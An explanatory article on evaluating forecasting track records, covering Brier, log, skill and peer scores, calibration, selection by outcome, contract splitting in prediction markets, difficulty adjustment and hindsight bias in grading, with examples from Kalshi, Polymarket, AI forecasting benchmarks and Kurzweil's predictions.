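# Judging forecasting track records: question selection, late grading and correlated outcomes

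## What a forecasting track record is and how it is scored

A forecasting track record is the set of a forecaster's past forecasts, together with their outcomes and scores. The forecaster may be a person, a panel of experts, a prediction market or an AI system. People use track records to decide how much weight to give a new forecast from the same source. Much of the method comes from meteorology. Meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade weather forecasts when Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) proposed what is now the most common score.

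A good forecasting record may reflect skill, but it may also reflect easy questions, generous grading or one lucky call that made many forecasts correct at once. Telling these explanations apart first requires understanding how the scores work.

### What makes a forecast scorable

A scorable forecast consists of a probability, the date the forecaster stated it, a deadline, and a rule for deciding what happened. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to make such forecasts. One question was whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or termination of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, 2026. The model received news published up to January 15 and gave a probability, and later news settled the answer. A remark that the tariffs "probably won't last" can't be scored this way,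 because it has no number, no deadline, and no rule for deciding whether a cut to 40% would make it true.

A question's resolution is the official decision on how it came out. On the online forecasting platform Metaculus, users can propose questions, which moderators review before publication. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* include a "Clairvoyance Test", named after the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could state definitively whether its criteria had come true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails the test, while a question about whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050 passes but covers only part of what the first question was about.

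Some questions cannot be resolved as planned, even when they are carefully worded. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annuls it when events overturn one of its assumptions. Neither kind counts towards anyone's score, so even a carefully kept record does not cover every question a forecaster answered.

### Who produces track records

Metaculus asks its users for probabilities and publishes their median, with more weight on recent forecasts, as the Community Prediction. Prediction markets also produce crowd forecasts, which combine the forecasts of many people. On Polymarket, a winning token pays $1 and a losing one nothing, so traders can read a price of 62 cents as a probability of about 62%. Anyone who posts a bond may propose an outcome, and a repeated dispute goes to a vote of token holders. Kalshi, a competing market, decides outcomes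 itself using the rules and source named in each contract, according to its *Market Outcomes*. Each market's track record consists of its prices, and it can be good even if most individual traders forecast poorly.

Superforecasters are people selected because they were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the project recruited thousands of volunteers and each year put the top 2% on teams for the following year. Organizers of expert panels instead choose members for their knowledge of a subject, whether or not anyone has scored their forecasts.

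AI systems are the newest source of forecasting records, and some benchmarks now test them on events that haven't happened yet. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) releases 1,000 questions every two weeks and compares AI systems with superforecasters and the general public. Prophet Arena, introduced in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), uses events from Kalshi and compares AI forecasts with the market price.

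### Accuracy, the Brier score and the logarithmic score

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of questions the forecaster got right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) counts a probability of 50% or more as a prediction of Yes and anything lower as a prediction of No.

Accuracy ignores how confident a forecaster is. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an event has a true probability of 60%, Alice forecasts 60% and Bob forecasts 100%. Both lean towards Yes, so both have an expected accuracy of 60%, although Alice is exactly right and Bob is badly overconfident. Someone who bet a large sum on Bob's forecast would have a 40% chance of losing it.

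The Brier score does separate them. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who forecasts 50% on every question always scores 0.25. In the example above, Alice's expected score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40.

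Published Brier scores come on two scales, and confusing them makes a forecaster's error look half or twice as large as it is. Brier added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so the original score runs from 0 to 2. Most recent work counts only one of them, so its scores run from 0 to 1. The Good Judgment Project's tournament used the original version, in which a score of 0.20 on a yes-or-no question equals 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale.

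The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so higher is better. A forecast of 80% scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the event happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it does not.

The log score and the Brier score differ most on confident mistakes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. If the event happens, the log score for the 99.9% forecast is 0.009 points higher. If it doesn't, the log score is 2.3 points lower, at −6.9 instead of −4.6, while the Brier score changes only from 0.980 to 0.998. A forecaster who said 0% about something that then happened would have a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

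The choice of score can decide which of two close rivals ranks first. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model with different scores as the reward and tested them on 965 held-out questions. The copy trained on the Brier score had the better Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653, while the copy trained on the log score had the better log score, −0.513 against −0.519. These gaps are tiny, but leaderboard rankings often depend on gaps of that size. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration together, which also makes it harder to publish only the most favorable result.

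### Proper scoring rules and the base-rate forecaster

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a worse expected score. The Brier and log scores are strictly proper, but accuracy is not, because it scores a forecast of 100% the same as one of 60%.

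Some scoring rules that look sensible reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome, and the question is whether a fair die will show a six. Metaculus calculates that the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while an answer of 5% scores 0.80. Forecasters can therefore improve their average score by exaggerating, and a track record based on this rule would partly measure whether they had noticed that.

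For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to prove propriety. Say an event has probability b and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)².

The second term is the penalty for stating a probability other than b, and it is zero only when p equals b. The first term remains however honest the forecaster is, and it equals the expected score of someone who knows only how often events of that kind happen (the base rate).

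A forecaster who always gives the base rate scores 0.25 on events with a 50% base rate and 0.0475 on events with a 5% base rate. So an average Brier score of 0.05 would be excellent on close elections but slightly worse than always giving the base rate on rare disasters. Brier made the same calculation for ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.10.

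Averages over mixed questions have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but gives only the base rate on the 50% questions, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another gives only the base rate on the 5% questions but improves the score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for an average of about 0.10. The second forecaster ranks higher because lower scores are better, though many users would pay more for the first.

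### Skill scores and peer scores

A skill score measures a forecaster against a reference forecast on the same questions. The general formula in Gneiting and Raftery divides the forecaster's improvement over the reference by the improvement that a perfect forecast would have made. For the Brier score, where perfection is 0, it comes down to

skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ reference's Brier score).

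A perfect forecaster gets 1, one who merely equals the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

A skill score depends on the reference forecast. In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the questions resolved Yes, so a forecaster who always gave that base rate would have had a Brier score of 0.204. The Brier-trained model scored 0.165, which is a skill score of 0.19 against that reference. Against a forecaster who always says 50%, the same answers would have a skill score of 0.34. The difference comes from knowing that most of the proposed events do not happen. A market price is a tougher reference. In the evaluation by Yang and colleagues, which covered events that resolved before October 11, 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187. GPT-5's skill score was therefore 0.26 against constant 50% forecasts but less than 0.02 against the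 market, and the margin of error was larger than the gap between GPT-5 and the market.

Gneiting and Raftery note that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, so a forecaster can sometimes gain by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. For the Brier skill score, this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows, so it matters mainly for short records.

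Metaculus's peer score compares a forecaster with everyone else who forecast the same question. It is the average difference between the forecaster's log score and each of the others' log scores, multiplied by 100. Suppose three people give 90%, 70% and 50% to an event that then happens. Their log scores are −0.11, −0.36 and −0.69, and their peer scores are +42, +4 and −46. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so a hard question does not lower everyone's score. However, a positive score shows only that a forecaster did better than the others on that question, which is easier when the others are weak. The score also depends on timing, because Metaculus averages it over the whole period a question is open and counts the time before a person's first forecast as zero.

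### Calibration and its limits

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, gives the example of a well-calibrated market, in which contracts that trade at 62 cents should come true about 62% of the time. The usual way to measure calibration is to sort forecasts into bins by stated probability, find the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. If seven of ten 80% forecasts come true, and two of ten 20% forecasts do, the gaps are 0.10 and 0, so the calibration error is 0.05.

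Good calibration is worth having, because it lets a reader take a probability at face value. It does not show that the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal conclave of 100 cardinals and one question about each: will this cardinal become pope? A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred comes true, and has told nobody anything. A rival gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and her 0.5% forecasts never do, so her calibration is worse. Scoring both sets of forecasts gives:

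| Forecaster | Calibration error | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0.0099 | −0.056 |
| 10% for five front-runners, 0.5% for the rest | 0.0098 | 0.0085 | −0.032 |

The rival is ahead on both proper scores. Her lead depends on the result of a single conclave, so if an outsider had won, her Brier score would have been 0.0104, slightly worse than the uninformed one. But Paleka and colleagues point out that calibration can mislead in the same way when the questions are independent.

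This also happens outside toy examples. Among the forecasters that Yang and colleagues tested, Meta's model Llama-4-Scout had a lower calibration error than the market (0.060 against 0.069) but a much worse Brier score (0.219 against 0.187). Anyone choosing between the two on calibration alone would have picked the weaker forecaster. Brier warned in 1950 that a good match between forecast and observed frequencies doesn't show how useful the forecasts are. In general, the most useful forecasts are close to 0% or 100% and turn out right.

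### How a record can mislead

A proper score, correctly calculated, can still give a false picture of the forecaster, and it can do so in five ways.

- **Chosen questions.** Whoever compiles the record may have picked easy or famous questions from the question pool, meaning all those that could have been scored, and a fair comparison then has to adjust for difficulty.
- **Late grading.** A grader who already knows the outcome can read a vague prediction in the forecaster's favor.
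- **Correlated outcomes.** When many questions depend on a shared cause, the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would be equally informative, can be far below the number on the page.
- **Choice of the best record.** The top scorer among many forecasters has usually had good luck as well as skill, so the winning score overstates the skill behind it, an effect known as the winner's curse.
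- **Leaked answers.** In a backtest, where a system forecasts past events as if from an earlier date, information from after that date may reach it, which is called temporal leakage.

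## Which questions were asked, and which were left out

The first step in checking a track record is to reconstruct the question pool by finding out who chose the questions, when they chose them, which questions dropped out, and on what date each forecast counted. This can take minutes if a tournament has published its list, but it may be impossible for a pundit whose record consists of whatever remarks somebody saved. If the pool can't be reconstructed, the record supports very few conclusions about the forecaster's skill.

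### How the mix of questions moves a score

On the earlier mix, where half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have one of 5%, a forecaster who knows only the base rates has an average Brier score of (0.25 + 0.0475) ÷ 2 = 0.149. If only a tenth of the questions have a 50% base rate, the same forecaster scores 0.068, so the error falls by more than half with no gain in skill.

For the 2024 US presidential election, Kalshi ran contracts on 56 states and districts, and its average Brier score on them was 0.041, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026). In the seven battleground states, its scores over the last month ranged from 0.094 to 0.281 and averaged 0.182, more than four times the overall figure. Most of the other contracts covered places where hardly anyone doubted the result, so the overall average understates Kalshi's error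 on close races.

The mix of topics also affects a forecaster's score. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six language models on 3,000 Polymarket questions. On events from mid-2025 onwards, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. The overall scores of the four Claude models tested differed by less than 0.01. The share of sports questions could therefore affect a score more than the choice of model, although the geopolitics score is based on only 34 questions.

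Skill scores can reproduce this problem, though they ought to solve it. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagined a planet with two islands where weather forecasting is impossible. A forecaster can do no better than state how often each kind of weather occurs on each island, so the skill score should be zero. One island is warm and the other cold, and the daily question is whether the temperature will be above zero. Suppose the answer is yes on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. A forecaster who gives those two numbers has a Brier score of 0.134. The pooled frequency of 50% scores 0.25, and measured against that, the forecaster has a skill score of 0.46. In Hamill and Juras's simulations, this false skill grew as the two climates became more different.

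Hamill and Juras found the same effect in 25 winters of rain forecasts for the contiguous United States. They used the equitable threat score, which counts correct forecasts of an event after subtracting the hits expected by chance. With all locations in one table, the forecasts scored about 0.415. When they sorted the locations into six groups by how often rain was heavy enough to count as an event, the groups' average score was about 0.28.

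The mixed question set above behaves like the two islands. Its pooled base rate is 27.5%, and a forecaster who always said 27.5% would score 0.199. Measured against that score, the base-rate forecaster's 0.149 gives a skill score of 0.25. Telling rare events from common ones takes knowledge when the sorting is hard, as it can be in world politics, where forecasters have no table of base rates to consult. But when the questions come in obvious types, such as giant earthquakes and close elections, readers can sort them without the forecaster's help.

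### Questions chosen because the event happened

People often judge forecasters by starting from a famous event and asking who saw it coming. Suppose an analyst lists 100 possible shocks for the coming year, such as coups and bank failures, and 10 of them occur. One forecaster gave every shock 10% and another gave every shock 60%. Their average Brier scores are:

| Forecast | All 100 possible shocks | The 10 that occurred |
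|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 60% every time | 0.34 | 0.16 |

Anyone who looks only at the shocks that occurred will prefer the second forecaster, who was wildly alarmist, to the first, who was perfectly calibrated.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the choice forecasters face between stating what they believe and looking good in the cases that the public will check. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, journalists attributed superior foresight to economists who had predicted it. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

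The dilemma follows from the expected Brier score, b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p², where b is the event's probability and p the forecast. The second term is the penalty for false alarms. Someone who scores only the events that happened removes that term, and what remains is smallest at p = 100%, whatever b may be. Partial selection distorts the incentive as well. If the compiler keeps every event that happened but only a share c of those that did not, the best forecast is

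p = b ÷ (b + c(1 − b)).

With b = 10% and c = 1/9, that comes to 50%. More generally, a proper scoring rule stops being proper when the compiler multiplies it by a weight that depends on the outcome.

Lerch and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by simulating 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part. Another ignored it and always gave the long-run average. A third knew it but exaggerated every forecast by adding 2.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Their mean squared errors across all outcomes were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 2.12, 4.30 and 1.61, so the third forecaster scored best. The distortion was worst when outcomes were hard to predict. When the predictable part was large enough relative to the noise, the first forecaster also scored best on the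 extreme outcomes.

They propose emphasizing extremes without selecting cases by outcome. A forecast of next year's inflation implies a probability that it will exceed 2%, 3%, 4% and so on, and each of these probabilities can have its own Brier score. A threshold-weighted score adds up these Brier scores, giving more weight to the high thresholds. It counts every year, including those with low inflation, so false alarms worsen an alarmist's score. In the simulation, one such score restored the correct order of the three forecasters, giving them 0.018, 0.019 and 0.575. But the best forecaster scored only slightly better than the uninformed one, and Lerch and colleagues found that statistical tests based on weighted scores generally did no better than tests based on ordinary ones.

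The equivalent for yes-or-no questions is to select them by something known beforehand, such as whether they concern bank failures, and to include those where no failure occurred. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping cases by the forecast instead of the outcome. Grouping the 100 shocks this way exposes the alarmist, who gave a 60% chance to events that happened 10% of the time.

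Press coverage of prediction markets often selects forecasts by outcome. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) recalled two elections that markets had mispriced. Kalshi and Polymarket had given the television personality Spencer Pratt about a 75% chance of advancing from the Los Angeles mayoral primary, and he came third. Kalshi had given Representative Thomas Massie a similar chance in a Republican primary. Fortune acknowledged that such odds left room for an upset. A perfectly calibrated market misses a quarter of its 75% forecasts, so the two misses are weak evidence of poor calibration without a count of the 75% forecasts that came true.

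Selection can also make a market look more accurate than it is. When Kalshi (2025) launched a research arm, it released a study comparing its inflation forecasts with Wall Street's. *Kalshi expands beyond prediction markets with new research unit* (Roy, 2025) reports that the company claimed a 40% accuracy edge, with better performance during shocks. If a shock means a month when inflation came out far from the consensus, the months are selected by their outcomes. The consensus is wrong in all of them by definition, and a rival whose forecasts were merely more scattered would often come closer.

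One prominent success can have a similar effect even when nobody has selected the cases. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi with surveys and other market forecasts in a Federal Reserve working paper. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Katz attributed much of Kalshi's advantage to the Fed's September 2024 meeting. A reader should want to see the comparison with and without that meeting. The same caution applies to collections of famous predictions about AI and to test questions written from news reports after the event.

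### Skipped questions and late forecasts

Forecasters also affect the selection by choosing which questions to answer. On the half-and-half mix, a base-rate forecaster who skips every 50% question improves their Brier score from 0.149 to 0.048. This can happen without bad faith, since people tend to answer questions they feel sure about.

Language models also leave questions unanswered. In the test by Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave usable answers to only 1,152 of roughly 1,500 questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, while the other models answered almost all of them. Li and colleagues therefore compared each pair of models only on questions both had answered. This removes the advantage of skipping hard questions, but the result holds only for the shared questions. A specialist who answers only questions about Japanese politics could beat a generalist on those questions and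 still be the worse choice for anything outside Japan.

Timing affects scores even more than skipping questions does, because most questions get easier as the deadline approaches. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and resolves Yes. One forecaster says 50% for 90 days and 95% for the last ten, which gives an average daily Brier score of 0.225. Another forecasts only on the last ten days, says 95%, and scores 0.0025, even though the two were equally accurate on those days.

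The cleanest fix is to compare forecasts of the same event on the same day. Because Kalshi listed its 2024 presidential contracts late, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* compares all forecasters only over the period when those contracts were open. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, applied the method to interest-rate decisions by four central banks. In its *Testing Polymarket’s “Most Accurate” Claim*, superforecasters had an average score of 0.135 over 1,756 daily forecasts, against 0.159 for Polymarket. Its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared forecasts for 16 races from the day before the election. Assuming the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. Matching by event and day rules out easier questions and later forecasts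 as explanations for the superforecasters' better scores, but the company has an obvious interest in these results and chose which comparisons to publish.

### What the accuracy figures for Polymarket and Kalshi measure

In August 2026, Polymarket's own page, *How accurate is Polymarket?*, gave an accuracy of 90.1% one month before resolution and 98.6% four hours before, with a Brier score of 0.0627. Jakobson's March 2025 press article, *Polymarket is Up to 94% Accurate In Predicting Outcomes*, reported 90% at one month and 94% at four hours. Those numbers came from the data scientist Alex McCullough, who had first removed extreme probabilities, according to *Polymarket Is 90% Accurate in Predicting World Events* (2025).

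Kalshi's researchers studied 2.3 million markets from the platform's launch in 2021 to mid-2026. Hoffman (2026), in *Kalshi banks on its predictions’ accuracy*, reported that the markets' Brier scores were 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier.

Independent researchers have produced less striking numbers. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis, found an overall skill score of 0.398 for Polymarket, with category scores ranging from 0.264 in sports to 0.565 in politics. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that Kalshi's prices were informative and grew more accurate towards closing, but had a favorite-longshot bias, with unlikely outcomes costing too much and likely ones too little. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues studied four platforms and concluded that the forecasts were well calibrated overall, as quoted in *Prediction Markets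 Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026).

| Source | Contracts | When the price counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How accurate is Polymarket?* | Resolved Polymarket contracts | 1 month; 4 hours before resolution | 90.1%; 98.6% correct |
| Kalshi's study, as reported by Hoffman | 2.3 million on Kalshi | 3 months before; just before closing | Brier score about 0.09; 0.02 |
| *The Price is (Almost) Right* | 188,509 on Polymarket | Daily prices | Skill score 0.398 |
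| Bürgi and colleagues | Over 300,000 on Kalshi | Various times up to closing | Informative, with favorite-longshot bias |
| Dickerson and colleagues, as quoted by Tabarrok | About 1 million on four platforms | Hours to years ahead | Well calibrated overall |

Studies differ even on the number of markets. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) counts 435,672 that settled on Polymarket between January 2021 and mid-March 2026. Li and colleagues drew their sample from more than 600,000. Some of the gap comes from different dates, and the rest must come from different rules for what to include.

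Many of these contracts are parts of a single question. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow’s High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) describes how Kalshi splits the next day's high temperature in a city into Yes-or-No contracts, such as "81°F or lower" and "82–83°F", exactly one of which resolves Yes. An election with many candidates can similarly be split into one contract per candidate, most of them near-certain to resolve No.

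Splitting a question into several contracts can make an uninformed forecaster look accurate. Suppose a temperature question has 11 contracts and a forecaster with no information gives each a probability of 1/11. Ten resolve No, as the low probabilities implied, so the forecaster's accuracy is 91% and the average Brier score per contract is 0.083. Both are slightly better than the platforms' own figures, Polymarket's for accuracy at one month and Kalshi's for Brier score at three months. The platforms' prices do contain information, and most of their contracts do not belong to sets of 11. But a reader cannot tell from an accuracy of 90% or a Brier score of 0.09 alone how much of the result comes from splitting.

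On Polymarket, 73.8% of contracts resolved No, according to the company's accuracy page, so someone who always predicted No would have been right nearly three times in four. McCullough removed extreme probabilities, which excluded many contracts that were almost certain to resolve No but also the market's most confident correct forecasts, so the resulting average describes only the contracts that remain.

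A better solution is to score each event once. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) does this for temperature questions with 7 to 11 contracts, rescaling the prices so they add up to 100% and summing the squared errors over all the contracts. The uninformed forecaster then scores between 0.857 and 0.909, which is too poor to be mistaken for skill. The thesis keeps the contracts separate but groups them by event when calculating the margin of error, which corrects that margin but doesn't change the average score.

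The forecast horizon affects which questions are counted as well as how hard they are. A February 2026 version of *How accurate is Polymarket?* gave 91.9% accuracy one month before resolution but only 88.2% one day before. Accuracy on the same markets should normally rise as the event approaches, so the two figures probably cover different markets. A contract that exists for only a week, for example, has no price from a month earlier. By August the one-day figure was 96.3%. That eight-point rise is probably due more to changes in the mix of contracts or the method than to better traders.

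Counting back from resolution also makes the date of the forecast depend on the outcome. If a minister resigns on March 10, a contract on whether she will resign by December 31 can resolve that day, and the price "one month before" is the February 10 price. If she stays, it is the price from around the start of December, when little time remains and No is the obvious forecast. Nobody could have known in February which date would count. Using the price on a fixed calendar date, or a fixed number of days after the question opens, avoids this problem.

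Kalshi's pool of questions is unusual because it includes so many short, recurring contracts that work much like coin tosses. In *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, Servan-Schreiber (2026) examined the prices of 347,373 Kalshi contracts halfway through their trading periods. Of these, 305,064 (88%) were priced between 45% and 50%, and most of those were contracts of this kind. The contracts in that price range had an average price of 47.5% and 45.8% of them resolved Yes, so they were well calibrated, but their Brier score must have been close to 0.25. Short-lived contracts cannot have had a price three months before closing, so the 0.09 in Kalshi's study comes from a different set of markets than the 0.02.

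This matters to the dispute over how to measure accuracy. After researchers scored political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign and criticized the results, a Kalshi representative told DL News that calibration was "the true way to measure accuracy". Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, answered a similar argument based on the million-contract study with a sports version of the conclave example, in which a market gives every team a 50% chance. Kalshi's 305,064 contracts come close to that. Decker's objection does not show that these markets are uninformative in general, since the thesis found positive skill scores in every domain.

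An average can also hide poor calibration, because opposite errors can partly cancel when they are pooled. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, prices in political markets stayed too close to 50%, while those in short-term weather markets were too far from it.

Topic mix can reverse a ranking. Servan-Schreiber, whose play-money platform Hypermind competes with Polymarket and Kalshi, compared the two on markets of general interest that had close counterparts elsewhere. Polymarket did better, scoring 0.165 on 259 markets against Kalshi's 0.199 on 183. When he reweighted both scores to match Hypermind's mix of topics, which has more economics and less sport, Kalshi did slightly better, with 0.151 against Polymarket's 0.155. The reversal depends on little data, because only about 13 of the Kalshi markets were on economics and the reweighting tripled their weight. Hypermind scored 0.119, but on different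 questions in different years, and Servan-Schreiber concluded only that the three platforms were in the same range.

Hoffman described Kalshi's average of 0.09 as on a par with superforecasters, but the superforecasters had answered different questions. A difference or a tie between two such averages could be due entirely to which questions each group answered.

### Remedies and where they fail

An organizer can fix the pool of questions by publishing them, or a rule that generates them, before anyone forecasts. One such rule is "every scheduled meeting of four central banks". Good Judgment's comparison nearly followed this rule, but covered only meetings for which both sides had forecasts. A fixed pool prevents selection by outcome, provided nobody can drop a question later. Annulled questions weaken that guarantee, so the organizer should list them with the reasons. A fixed pool can still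 be made up of easy questions.

Compulsory coverage stops forecasters from choosing among the questions. Everyone must answer every question by the same date, and a missing answer receives a default forecast. If Claude Sonnet 4.6's 350 missing answers counted as forecasts of 50%, its Brier score would rise from 0.189 to 0.203. If they counted as forecasts of the base rate, it would rise to about 0.195. Either default would move it from just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.192, to just behind. If the default were the crowd forecast, forecasters could get the crowd's accuracy by not answering. The rule also assumes that people will make an effort on questions they would rather skip. Language models can easily answer thousands of questions, but human volunteers may guess or leave, and those who stay are not a random sample.

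Skill scores can be calculated for any set of questions, but they assume that the reference forecast fairly measures how difficult each question was. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather research center, lists the usual references as chance, persistence (no change from the latest observation) and the long-run frequency. A poorly chosen reference can also mislead readers about how contested the questions were. Of Hypermind's yes-or-no markets, 62% resolved No. On the 0-to-2 scale that Servan-Schreiber uses, a forecaster who was always certain of No would have scored 0.767, worse than the 0.500 for constant forecasts of 50%. Servan-Schreiber takes this as a sign that the questions were contested, but certainty is a poor strategy whenever 38% of events happen, and a constant forecast of 38% would have scored 0.471, better than chance.

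To avoid false skill from pooling, Hamill and Juras recommend calculating a separate skill score for each group of questions with a similar base rate, then averaging the scores, weighted by group size. They also suggest redefining the event so that its base rate is the same everywhere, for instance by asking whether a temperature will be in the top tenth for that place. A simple test is to apply the whole calculation to forecasts based only on the base rates and check that the result is zero. These methods work well for weather, which has decades of observations, but badly for one-off political questions, where groups are small and the base rate is itself a guess.

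Difficulty adjustment estimates how hard each question was from the scores of everyone who answered it. In the usual version, a regression treats each score as the sum of a question effect, a forecaster effect and noise. Suppose two forecasters have these Brier scores:

| | Easy question | Middling question | Hard question | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.04 | 0.16 | skipped | 0.10 |
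| Ben | skipped | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.22 |

Ana has the better average, but Ben did better by 0.04 on the one question they both answered. The regression assumes that this gap is the same on every question, so Ben would have scored 0.00 on the easy question and Ana 0.36 on the hard one. The adjusted averages are then 0.147 for Ben and 0.187 for Ana. ForecastBench ranks forecasters with a similar adjustment.

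The correction in this example depends entirely on one shared question. Without any overlap between forecasters, direct or through others, it could not be estimated. The method also assumes a constant gap between forecasters, which is implausible. If Ana had scored 0.02 on the easy question, Ben's estimated score would be −0.02, which is impossible. The most serious problem is the assumption that forecasters skip questions for reasons unrelated to how well they would have done compared with others. Specialists routinely violate it by choosing questions on which they have an edge, so the regression overstates their general skill. Late forecasts need a further adjustment for the date, or the advantage of starting late will be counted as skill.

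A fixed pool of questions that every forecaster must answer is the best starting point for a new record, especially one for AI systems, because it needs the fewest assumptions about missing answers. If an existing record has gaps, comparing forecasters on shared questions and dates is easier to check than a regression, and the two methods should at least agree on who is ahead.

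## Fixing the wording and the grading before the outcome is known

After an organizer fixes the question pool, someone still has to grade each forecast. If the wording is vague and the grader already knows what happened, the grade may depend more on the grader than on the forecaster. To check for this, two careful readers can each list the outcomes that would make the forecast right, working only from its text. If their lists differ, the grade was not fixed in advance.

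### How knowing the outcome changes the grade

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In a 1975 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff had people read a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then give probabilities for four possible endings. He told one group nothing about how the war ended, and told each of the other groups that a different ending was the true one. The group that was told nothing gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while the group told that the British had won gave it 57%. A Gurkha victory got 21% from the group that was told nothing and 38% from the group told that the Gurkhas had won. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and most of the effect remained, so telling a grader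 to ignore the outcome is a weak safeguard.

Tetlock, who followed political experts' forecasts for about two decades, found that experts whose forecasts had failed often said they had been almost right, or right but early. Some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power pointed to the failed coup of August 1991, which they thought had nearly succeeded. Others blamed a shock that they said nobody could have foreseen. Such arguments are sometimes correct, but experts whose forecasts had come true rarely said they had been almost wrong. A grader who gives credit for near misses without taking any away for lucky hits therefore inflates scores.

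### Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 in enough detail for several people to grade it. Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) counts 147 predictions, of which he judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He had earlier counted only 108 predictions in the same book, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*.

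Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, divided the predictions into 172 statements and recruited volunteers to grade each one as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false. Nine volunteers gave 531 grades, about three per statement, and one of them graded all 172. Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) reports that they rated 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering website Youtopia, rated 30% true and 57% false.

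| Graders | Number of predictions | Fully correct | Including nearly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, as reported by IEEE Spectrum | 108 | 82% | 94% |
| Kurzweil in 2010 | 147 | 78% | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 | 27% | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | – | 30% |

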